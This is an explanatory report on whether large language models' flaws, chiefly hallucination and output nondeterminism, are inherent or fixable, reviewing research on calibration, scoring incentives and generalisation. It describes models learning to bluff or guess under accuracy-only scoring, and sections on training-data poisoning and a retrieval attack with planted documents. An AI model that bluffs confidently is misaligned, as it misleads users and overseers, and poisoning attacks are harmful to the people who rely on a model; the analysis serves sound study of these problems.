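# Are the flaws of large AI models inherent or fixable?

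## What it means for a flaw to be inherent

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce fluent answers to almost any question, but some of those answers are false. In May 2025 a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked a Chinese model called DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the group, Adam Tauman Kalai. They asked for a date only if the model knew it ("If you know, just respond with DD-MM"). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that in three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

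Such an answer is usually called a hallucination. Some people consider it a bug that engineers will eventually fix, while others say it is simply how the system works. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The definition of insanity is doing the same thing over and over*, argues that one could blame a bug if only one company's model hallucinated, but ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral, Llama and Grok all do, so the fault must be "absolutely core to how LLMs work". Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, was more sympathetic to the technology but described hallucination similarly. In a post reproduced by Willison (2023), he wrote that it is "just the LLM doing what it always does", since the model produces true and false sentences in the same way. Karpathy still considered hallucination a problem in the assistants that companies build on top of a model, according to The Decoder's *Here is an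 interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*.

Both sayings conflate where a flaw comes from with whether anyone can remove it. A flaw can follow from the way a system works and still disappear when its makers build the system differently. Here, an inherent flaw is one that remains however well the system is implemented, and calling a flaw inherent means little without specifying what it is inherent to. Whether a flaw is inherent matters most where an error can kill. A system with an inherent flaw can take such a role only with something around it that catches the errors. If the flaw instead comes from a choice its makers made, they can change that choice.

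### How a model is made and used

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text and outputs a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then turns those scores into probabilities.

Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that word a little more probable. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, none of this text is labelled "true" or "false". The model is given only examples of fluent language, which it learns to approximate. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour with examples, ratings and rewards, turning a predictor of text into an assistant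 that answers questions.

When someone uses the finished model, the software runs it on the question, picks one token according to the probabilities (a step called sampling), adds that token to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop doesn't look anything up, though developers often attach a search engine or other tools. If the question is about a birthday, a date is a very probable continuation, so the model outputs some date.

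In this report, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. Brittleness is failure caused by a change in the input that should not matter, such as rewording a question. Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. The number of uses matters because a system that handles each request correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, has only about a 37% chance of handling a hundred requests without an error. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can directly or indirectly injure or kill people, such as an aircraft's flight controls or an insulin pump.

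### Four possible sources of a flaw

Some flaws would affect anything that learns from limited evidence with limited resources. OpenAI gives the example of an algorithm that sorts photographs of pets. With enough labelled pictures, it learns to tell cats from dogs. If the pictures are labelled with the pets' birthdays instead, it will always make errors, however advanced it is, because a photograph doesn't show the pet's birthday. No engineering can remove this kind of limit on what can be learned. But a model that lacks the information to answer correctly need not give a false answer. It can abstain, either by declining to answer or by responding "I don't know."

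Other flaws come from the pretraining objective and its data. Models can reproduce the errors and half-truths in their training text, but some hallucination would remain even if that text were clean. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated pretrained model must hallucinate at a certain rate on arbitrary facts, meaning those it can't work out from patterns in the data. A model is calibrated if, roughly, the probabilities it gives to claims match how often such claims are true. The result holds for any architecture. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect such a model to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. The paper finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about arithmetic or facts that appear repeatedly, and it suggests post-training as a remedy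 for hallucinations about arbitrary facts. This flaw is therefore inherent to pretraining, but not necessarily to the product that people use.

Current post-training and evaluation practices are another source of flaws. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none, so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. The guessing results from how developers set up the training, not from a programming mistake, and they could set it up differently.

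The remaining kind of flaw is faulty implementation, where a program doesn't do what its programmers intended. Only this kind is a bug in the ordinary sense, and someone fixes it by finding the wrong line and correcting it.

Marcus's argument from the five chatbots makes an ordinary bug unlikely, since five companies would hardly make the same mistake. But the flaw could still come from shared practices, because these companies pretrain their models in much the same way and compete on many of the same tests. A flaw can also have several sources at once. Kalai's false birthdays probably arose partly because the fact was rare or missing in the data, partly because training favours text resembling the data, and partly because scoring rewards guessing. The three wrong dates alone are not enough to determine how much each source contributed.

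### A worked example: one input, different outputs

The three attempts at Kalai's birthday also produced different answers to the same question. Some people describe such variation as a property of neural networks, the family of functions that includes language models. The engineer Mary Cummings, for example, calls neural networks nondeterministic. This variation is a good test of the four sources because engineers have traced its causes in detail.

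Most of the variation is deliberate. If *z* is the model's score for a token, the software gives that token a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature, and then draws a token at random. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first wins 73% of the draws at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and nearly all of them as the temperature approaches 0. At exactly 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Randomness makes the text more varied, which is more useful for brainstorming than for medical records. Whoever runs the model can choose whether to use it, because the weights do not require it. Even random draws can be repeated, because the random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same state.

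Users don't always get to make that choice. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, tells users that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the temperature setting and that OpenRouter will ignore it. Bugs can also override the user's choice. Engineers at the software company Coveo, while assessing Amazon's Nova models, set the temperature to 0 and still got varying answers. LangChain AWS, a library that connects programs to Amazon's models, had treated the 0 as if no value had been given and dropped the setting, so Amazon's service used its default of 0.7. The bug was fixed on January 14, 2026. Agno, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, fixed the same kind of mistake in its connection to Claude.

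Yet outputs vary even when the temperature really is 0, and the explanation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. A language model does a huge number of additions for each token.

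Rounding alone does not explain the variation, because the same additions in the same order always round the same way. Something must change the order. Models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once, but the operations that produce a model's output hardly ever depend on which calculation finishes first. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), contradicting the many engineers who thought the order changed because whichever calculation finished first was added first. The researchers multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got identical results down to the last bit.

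Other users' requests change the order in which a server adds numbers. To use a GPU efficiently, the server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. When the batch is large, each of the processor's cores can compute a whole sum. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore how the results are rounded. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the change looks random to them, but the server would produce exactly the same results if every customer sent the same requests at the same moments.

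The differences are tiny and usually don't change the output. But when two tokens nearly tie for the highest score, they can change which one the model picks, and from then on the model is continuing a different text. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Such a divergence can do more harm when a model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the batch size and the number and version of the GPUs can change a reasoning model's accuracy on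 tests.

He's group removed the variation by fixing the order of the additions whatever the batch size. This meant rewriting three operations. The hardest was attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. There, the group fixed the size of the pieces each sum is split into, instead of their number, so a sum over 1,000 entries always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With the new code, all thousand answers about Feynman were identical, but the code ran more slowly. On a smaller Qwen model, a job of a thousand short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after some improvement, which is about 60% longer than with the standard software.

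Others have since reduced the slowdown, though it depends on the setting. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adopting the method in SGLang, a widely used program for running models, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown there at about 34%. The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a repeatable answer can force every request in its batch through the slower code and cut the server's output by 56%. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model whose developers wrote code that gives repeatable results in both training and use from the start, with "minimal performance overhead".

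The repair is also less complete than its name suggests. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and of vLLM, a similar program, in four configurations. They varied the batch, how the software split long prompts, and its reuse of stored results. Three of the four configurations passed every comparison on one of Meta's Llama models, but all four showed mismatches under every kind of change on one of Google's Gemma models. The test was strict because it compared the models' raw scores bit by bit, and a mismatch in those scores need not change any words in the output. The same group then built a program with a machine-checked proof of repeatability. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though so far it runs only on a single GPU and is slower than the standard modes of competing programs.

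So the variation is not inherent to neural networks. Every finite computer rounds, but the same operations in the same order round the same way each time. Pretraining supplies probabilities, some of them nearly tied, and does not determine how to choose among them. The dropped zero was a bug, while the random draw and the shifting batches are choices about how to run a model, the first made for variety and the second for speed. People can change these choices, as they can change the training and scoring habits, but doing so involves trade-offs.

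Making a model's answers repeatable does not make them true. Qin and colleagues note that a program that returned only zeros would satisfy their definition of determinism. Had DeepSeek-V3 run in a repeatable mode, it would have given the same date in all three attempts at Kalai's birthday, quite possibly a wrong one, and the reader would have lost a useful warning. Kalai and colleagues mention that researchers use disagreement among a model's answers to related questions to detect hallucinations. Repeatability does let an engineer reproduce a failure and study it, which is very useful in safety work. But the model still answers some questions wrongly, now on every run, and the engineer still has to find out which ones.

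## The view that the flaws are built in

Some critics expect that people will always find wrong answers from large AI models, because they think the errors come from the way developers build the models. Their reasons, which people often conflate, concern what a model learns to do, where its training data come from, and how far any neural network can generalize beyond those data. A better training objective might fix the first problem but not the others, so each needs its own test.

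### Likely text and true text

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors gave the best-known version of the argument about objectives in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They started from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as words and sentences, with meanings. The training text contains only the forms, so a model can learn which words tend to follow which, but its training never connects the words to the things they are about. Bender and her co-authors called such a model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together pieces of language according to probability and "without any reference to meaning".

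The mathematics of pretraining supports part of this view. Pretraining minimises a total penalty, to which each word adds −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. Suppose 70 passages call Napoleon short and 30 correctly call him average. If the model gives "short" a probability of *p* and "average" the rest, the total penalty is −70 log *p* − 30 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 0.7. The formula doesn't depend on how tall Napoleon was. At a temperature of 0, the model would call him short every time.

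Bender, Gebru and colleagues worried most that readers would naturally assume someone meant something by a fluent sentence. They cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Anyone who saw only the Hebrew had no way to notice the mistake.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, go further and tie hallucination to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They write that a transformer must always continue the text and cannot abstain. But it can continue the text with "I don't know". Their main example is a prompt asking how studying under Galileo, who lived some 1,900 years later, influenced Aristotle's philosophy. They concede that further training and systems that look up facts have made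 the leading models less likely to accept the false premise, but they consider these to be filters that hide the flaw. If the filters catch enough errors, though, users get a more truthful product even if the flaw remains.

The most direct reply is that developers no longer train models only to predict text. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points to newer training for following instructions and for reasoning step by step. When developers reward a model for the right answer to a maths problem, the reward depends on truth, at least as far as they can check it. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues object in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can teach a model to bluff. They add that rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that the reasoning is sound. These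 are good objections to particular rewards, but developers can choose others. Like Kalai and Vempala's proof, the argument from the objective leaves open what post-training can do.

If the pretraining objective determined how often a model's answers are false, post-training would hardly change that rate. The errors would also cluster on topics where the training text is wrong or sparse. Researchers can test both predictions by asking a model the same questions before and after post-training.

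### Data from a billion strangers

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) focuses more on security than truth. It argues that nobody can give a very large model strong privacy or strong resistance to poisoning without a serious loss of accuracy. Privacy here means not revealing what individual people wrote, and poisoning means planting text in the training data to change the model's behaviour.

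They first argue that developers have a strong incentive to use text that nobody has vetted, because there is so much of it and more data makes models more accurate. English Wikipedia had about 4 billion words when they wrote. All the world's books have perhaps 10 trillion, and many of those books are outdated or prejudiced. A billion people who each write 300 words a day produce about a thousand trillion words in a decade, a hundred times as many as the books contain. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, a Google model from 2022.

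The people who write this text also differ, for example in how they finish sentences such as "my name is" or "vaccines are", and collecting more text from each of them would not make them agree. This makes it hard to tell a saboteur from an honest person with unusual opinions. The most accurate models tend to memorise their training data, which takes a huge number of weights. This number is called the model's dimension, *d*, because the weights can serve as the coordinates of a point in *d*-dimensional space.

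For each person's text, the training algorithm computes a gradient, a list of *d* numbers showing how to change the weights to fit that text better. It averages the gradients, uses the average to adjust the weights, and repeats. A method that could securely learn anything could also securely compute an average, so a limit on secure averaging also limits secure learning in general.

The limit for poisoning has a short proof. Suppose 1,000 people, one of them a saboteur, each submit a number between −1 and 1. One person submits 1 and the other 999 submit −1. The average of the honest numbers is −1 if the saboteur submitted the 1, and about −0.998 if the saboteur is among the 999. An algorithm estimating the honest average receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.001 in one of them. More generally, with *f* saboteurs among *N* people and gradients of length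 at most Δ, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than *f*Δ/(*N* − *f*).

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a standard definition of privacy called differential privacy, which requires that removing one person's data barely change the probability of any outcome. They adapt a theorem showing that, for some data, the squared error of a private average is at least roughly *d*Δ²/*N*², where *d* is the number of weights and *N* is the number of people, ignoring logarithms and a factor that grows as the privacy guarantee gets stricter. They expect Δ² to grow in proportion to *d*, as it would if the typical entry in a gradient stayed the same size. The bound then becomes *d*²/*N*², so a small error requires far more people than weights. A model with a trillion weights would need data from far more than a trillion people, which no developer could get.

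These errors seem less alarming when compared with the size of the gradients. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' example, a model has 10¹² weights and one person in a thousand is malicious. No method can guarantee a squared error below 10⁶, but the squared length of a gradient can be as large as 10¹². The saboteurs can thus shift the average by about a thousandth of the maximum length, which equals their share of the people. On the same scale, the privacy bound is *d*/*N*², or one in a million for a billion people, before the factor for strictness. A small shift could still do harm if saboteurs aimed it at one topic over many rounds of training, but the theorems do not show that it would.

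The theorems also assume the worst possible data and a saboteur who can submit any gradient, whereas someone who plants text controls the gradient only indirectly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that the two attacks are equally harmful, but it covers linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than neural networks. The most important assumption is that people's data differ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues grant that if everyone's data were alike and plentiful, developers could train a model that resists poisoning as long as most people were honest, but they consider such data unrealistic for language.

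Developers can now change some of these conditions by filtering web text and using models to write some of their training data, which reduces the share that strangers control. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expected that training only on vetted data would greatly reduce accuracy, and that further training on smaller, more reliable datasets would help but guarantee little. Filters can also be crude. Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a dataset whose makers discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly about sex, which probably also removed writing by gay and transgender people. The models that write training data learned from strangers' writing in the first place, and Mohsin and colleagues warn that machine-written text can pass one model's errors on to the next. Still, Bender, Gebru and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can document, so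 they considered the data problem at least partly a matter of choice.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' view would be hard to defend if a model trained only on vetted and machine-written text matched the best models trained on the open web. It would gain support if models with strict privacy guarantees stayed far less accurate than models without them, or if small amounts of planted text kept changing the behaviour of new models despite filtering.

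### Beyond the training examples

Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise well to cases like their training examples and badly to cases far from them. Vetting every page of the training data would not solve this. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he calls it "an inherent problem" and attributes it to the "localism" of training. For example, suppose a simple network learns to copy binary numbers, but all its training numbers are even, so the last digit is always 0. The weights that produce the last digit have never had to produce a 1, so the network will probably end its copy of an odd number with 0. A person would have grasped the rule and copied the 1.

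Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker studied a similar problem in the English past tense in the 1990s. English speakers can add *-ed* to a verb they have never heard, as in Pinker's "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". Marcus and Pinker argued that people learn irregular verbs by similarity but apply a rule to regular ones. Marcus sees the same weakness in a driverless car that crashed into an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that the car's system had not trained on pictures of one. Marcus would want the car to follow a general rule against hitting big objects, whichever way up they are.

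In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), Marcus found further support in an Apple study of models that reason at length before answering. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A Claude model solved it less than 80% of the time with seven discs, which takes at least 127 moves, and almost never with eight, which takes at least 255. Giving the models the solution algorithm did not help. Marcus acknowledged that many people also fail with eight discs, but said that people invented computers to do such things reliably.

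The puzzle is an imperfect test of generalisation because the larger versions are also longer. A model could know the rule and still slip somewhere in 255 moves, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that such errors compound. But occasional slips don't fully explain the result. If every move is equally risky, a model that gets through 127 moves 78% of the time should get through 255 about 61% of the time. A single reader reported in a comment under the article that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the eight-disc puzzle. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

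*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* offers a more general reply. Modern models train on trillions of tokens and can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers have also used meta-learning, in which a network practises learning many tasks, to train networks to combine familiar parts in new ways, much as people do. These results are evidence against the idea that no neural network can learn a general rule, but they do not show that a large language model will apply the right rule in an emergency it has never encountered.

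Marcus doubts that more data will fix the flaws. In *Breaking news*, he quotes a study of models that handle both images and text, which found that they need exponentially more data for each equal step of improvement. If each step takes ten times the data, three steps take a thousand times as much. He predicts diminishing returns as suitable data run out, and he told an interviewer in Hoffmann's *'Not on the Best Path'* that language models had already reached that point. If he is right, each new model will improve less than the last and will keep failing on unusual cases that a program with explicit rules handles easily.

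The claim about unusual cases is difficult to test fairly. Developers rarely publish their training data, so a critic can always explain a model's failure afterwards by saying the data lacked such cases, and its success by saying the data included them. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the unfamiliar cases in advance, such as newly invented verbs or puzzles larger than any published example. Marcus does not think the flaw is inherent to AI as a whole. He favours combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules as a calculator does.

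### One thesis from five limits

Mohsin and colleagues try to combine arguments like these into a single theory. They describe five limits on language models and trace them to the same three causes: no algorithm can answer certain questions, training data contain too few examples of rare facts, and a finite model can store only so much. They conclude that failures "scale with capability" and that making models larger cannot eliminate them, but they prove only some of the links between the causes and the limits.

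| Link in the argument | Support offered |
| --- | --- |
| Models hallucinate | Four theorems and a lemma, plus a survey of studies |
| Models make poor use of long inputs | Three lemmas under simplified assumptions, plus a survey |
| Models reason unreliably | A survey and an argument from the training objective |
| Models misuse documents they retrieve | A survey, with formulas but no full proofs |
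| Models that combine images and text inherit these flaws | Seven propositions with brief justifications, plus a survey |
| All five limits have the same causes | Assertion, without a derivation |

Three of the theorems use diagonalisation and the halting problem, tools from the theory of computation, to show that every model must answer some questions wrongly. One of them states that each model makes infinitely many errors, but the printed proof guarantees only one. The proof uses the formula *k* mod (*k* + 1) to determine which model to contradict. This always equals *k*, so the proof contradicts each model only once. It is easy to repair by listing every model infinitely often.

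The fourth theorem has a more serious problem. It says that learning *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error rate of ε takes on the order of (*m*/ε²) log(*m*/δ) examples, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The facts might be whether each of a million people was born in an even-numbered year. But the proof treats a sufficient number of examples as the number required. If the examples contain no mistakes, a learner can memorise each fact the first time it comes up, which takes roughly a ten-thousandth as many examples for an error rate of 1%. A model still cannot know an arbitrary fact that its data never mention.

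The clearest result about long inputs is that a relevant token gets less attention as the input grows, unless the model also raises its score relative to the others. A model gives each earlier token a score and divides its attention in proportion to the exponentials of the scores. Suppose the one relevant token scores 5 and all the others score 0. It gets about 13% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, but only 0.15% among 100,000. To keep half of the attention, its lead must grow with the logarithm of the input's length, from about 7 for a thousand tokens to about 14 for a million. This growth is slow, and models might well learn it in training. The result shows that a model must learn to increase the lead, but it doesn't show that models fail to do so.

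The surveyed studies are often more worrying than the proofs. In one, GPT-4, a model from 2023, got more than 90% of its claims about very popular subjects right, but fewer than 40% of its claims about obscure people. In another, attackers planted five documents per question in collections of around a million, and about 90% of the attacks succeeded. So few documents can have this much influence because a retrieval system picks the texts most similar to the question instead of averaging over all of them. However, these studies measured particular systems, and developers can build different ones.

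None of the theorems implies that failures grow with capability. A model could be wrong about infinitely many questions and still make half as many errors as its predecessor on the questions people ask. Mohsin and colleagues leave measuring the unavoidable failure rate under realistic conditions to future work. But their thesis suggests that error rates on rare facts and long inputs will level off well above zero as models grow, even when developers work specifically to reduce them.

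## The view that the flaws come from training and scoring choices

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept that pretraining produces false statements, but they deny that a finished chatbot has to make them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April, they describe hallucination as a result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, which would benefit if the flaw were fixable. But their case rests on theorems and an experiment with public code, so others can check it.

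In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots responded with "I don't know". The article explains why pretraining leads to such answers and why post-training hasn't stopped them.

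### From judging statements to making them

Kalai and Vempala illustrate the gap between likely and true text with a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", which is a good prediction. If the same model wrote whole sentences about who ate what for lunch, and where and why, they would be plausible but nearly all false.

Kalai and colleagues work out how often this must happen by comparing generating statements with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. They divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. The training text comes from a probability distribution, *p*, which they assume gives errors zero probability, so bad data can't explain the result. The model learns a distribution, *q*, and its error rate, *H*, is the total probability that *q* gives to the statements in *E*.

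In the simpler task, an examiner draws a valid statement from *p* half of the time and picks an error at random, each equally likely, the other half. The model's probabilities supply the verdict. A statement *x* counts as valid if *q*(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. The misclassification rate, *M*, is the share of statements that this rule labels wrongly. Theorem 1 holds for any error-free *p* and any *q*:

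*H* ≥ 2*M* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. Let *T* be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then δ is the absolute difference between *q*(*T*), which is how often the model generates statements from *T*, and *p*(*T*), which is how often they occur in the distribution behind the training text.

Suppose the statements give the birthdays of 1,000 equally well-known people. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The training text leaves out 200 of the birthdays. The model gives each of the 800 birthdays it has seen the correct probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it can only spread 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The rule therefore labels the 200 missing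 birthdays as errors. They make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so *M* is 0.1. The 800 known birthdays have a total probability of 0.8 under both *p* and *q*, so δ is 0. The theorem then implies that *H* is at least 0.2 − 0.003, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because 1 in 365 of its guesses about the missing birthdays is right.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. The first kind is a false statement that the model rates above the threshold. The examiner picks such a statement with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, so it adds at least twice as much to *H* as to *M*. The second kind is a true statement that the model rates below the threshold. A calibrated model must generate statements from below the threshold as often as they occur in *p*. Few of those it generates can be true,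 since at most |*V*| true statements fall below the threshold and the model generates each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be false. The term |*V*|/|*E*| allows for the few true ones, and δ allows for imperfect calibration.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is of little use without knowing the size of *M*, which depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise mistakes in words it has rarely seen. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples.

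The mathematician Alan Turing realised that this fraction estimates how often the next example will be something new. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 birthday notices concern people who appear in no other notice. If one of the 1,000, picked at random, had arrived last, the chance that it concerned somebody new would be 20%, so a further notice has about the same chance. Training gives the model no information about that new person's birthday. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, formalises this by treating the missing birthdays as drawn at random after training, so nothing in the model can depend on them, whatever its architecture.

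For birthdays, the lower bound on the error rate is the singleton rate minus 2/364, minus (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, minus δ, where *N* is the number of training examples. It holds with at least 99% probability. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the corrections other than δ come to two percentage points, so a calibrated pretrained model must err at least 18% of the time. Their total shrinks as *N* grows, which is why the paper gives the figure simply as 20%. The bound is nearly exact, because the same supplement describes a calibrated algorithm that memorises every birthday it sees and guesses the others, and its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

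The 20% figure is only an illustration, and the bound applies when questions about a fact come up as often as the fact does in the training text. But collecting more text may not help much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the dataset grows.

Including many examples of "I don't know" in the training text doesn't help either. The algorithm that guesses the missing birthdays also abstains at exactly the rate found in the training text, and it still errs at nearly the full rate. People write "I don't know" about things they don't know, so a model that imitates them learns how often to say it, but not when it doesn't know the answer itself.

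Some errors don't come from facts being rare in the training data. Country capitals appear so often that almost none are mentioned only once, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one, so a better model solved the problem without having to abstain.

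### How abstention escapes the bound

If δ is large, the right-hand side of the theorem can fall below zero, and a model with no errors becomes possible. But pretraining keeps δ small. Suppose a model generates the statements in *T* 70% of the time, although they make up 80% of the distribution behind the training text. Multiplying their probabilities by a factor slightly above 1, and lowering the others to compensate, would improve the model's predictions and reduce its training penalty. As this factor moves away from 1, the penalty changes at a rate equal to δ, ignoring the sign. So while δ is above zero, the penalty can still be reduced, and a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should finish pretraining with δ near zero. This is consistent with OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which found that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after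 post-training.

In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on Kalai's MIT lecture, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the theorem against models that never err. A model that always outputs "I don't know" gives that sentence a probability of 1, although it is rare in ordinary text, so δ is close to 1. A model that matches the training distribution perfectly has a δ of 0, but it classifies almost every statement correctly, so *M* is near 0. No developer could collect enough text to train such a model.

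A useful model has to fall somewhere between these extremes. In the example of the 1,000 birthdays, if post-training teaches the model to answer "I don't know" about the 200 people whose birthdays it never saw, it makes no errors. Since *T* now includes "I don't know", *q*(*T*) is 1 while *p*(*T*) is still 0.8, so δ is 0.2. The bound becomes 0.2 − 0.003 − 0.2, which is below zero and so rules out nothing. The model is now worse at predicting new text, in which people do mention those birthdays, so pretraining alone wouldn't produce it.

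This is why Kalai and Santosh Vempala warned readers not to take their proof to mean that hallucination is inevitable. The 2025 preprint calls it inevitable "only for base models", which have had no post-training. Vempala, a co-author, went further in a talk that December, saying that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

The word "calibration" has two meanings here. A model that abstains well is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, because it produces "I don't know" far more often than people write it. But abstaining well still requires calibration in the other sense, which is a good estimate of how likely each of the model's answers is to be right.

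### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors survive post-training because of the usual scoring, under which a guess may earn a point but "I don't know" never does. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get a 5 or 6. Even if developers don't train models on these tests directly, they use the scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, which favours models that guess.

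Two OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini was less accurate, at 16.0%, but it answered only 20.8% wrongly and declined 63.2%. The researchers then added an instruction to each question, saying that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. The weights hadn't changed, so the instruction alone had more than tripled the number of false answers. This is strong evidence that the rate of hallucination depends on more than what a model knows.

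The traditional remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. An answer with a probability *c* of being right has an expected score of *c* − *L*(1 − *c*). This is above zero when *c*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, so a model should answer only if *c* exceeds the threshold

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is 75%. An answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so answering is better. Penalties of 1 and 9 give thresholds of 50% and 90%. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so its threshold is 0. An examiner can create the same incentive by giving nothing for a wrong answer and, for abstaining, a fraction of a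 point equal to the threshold.

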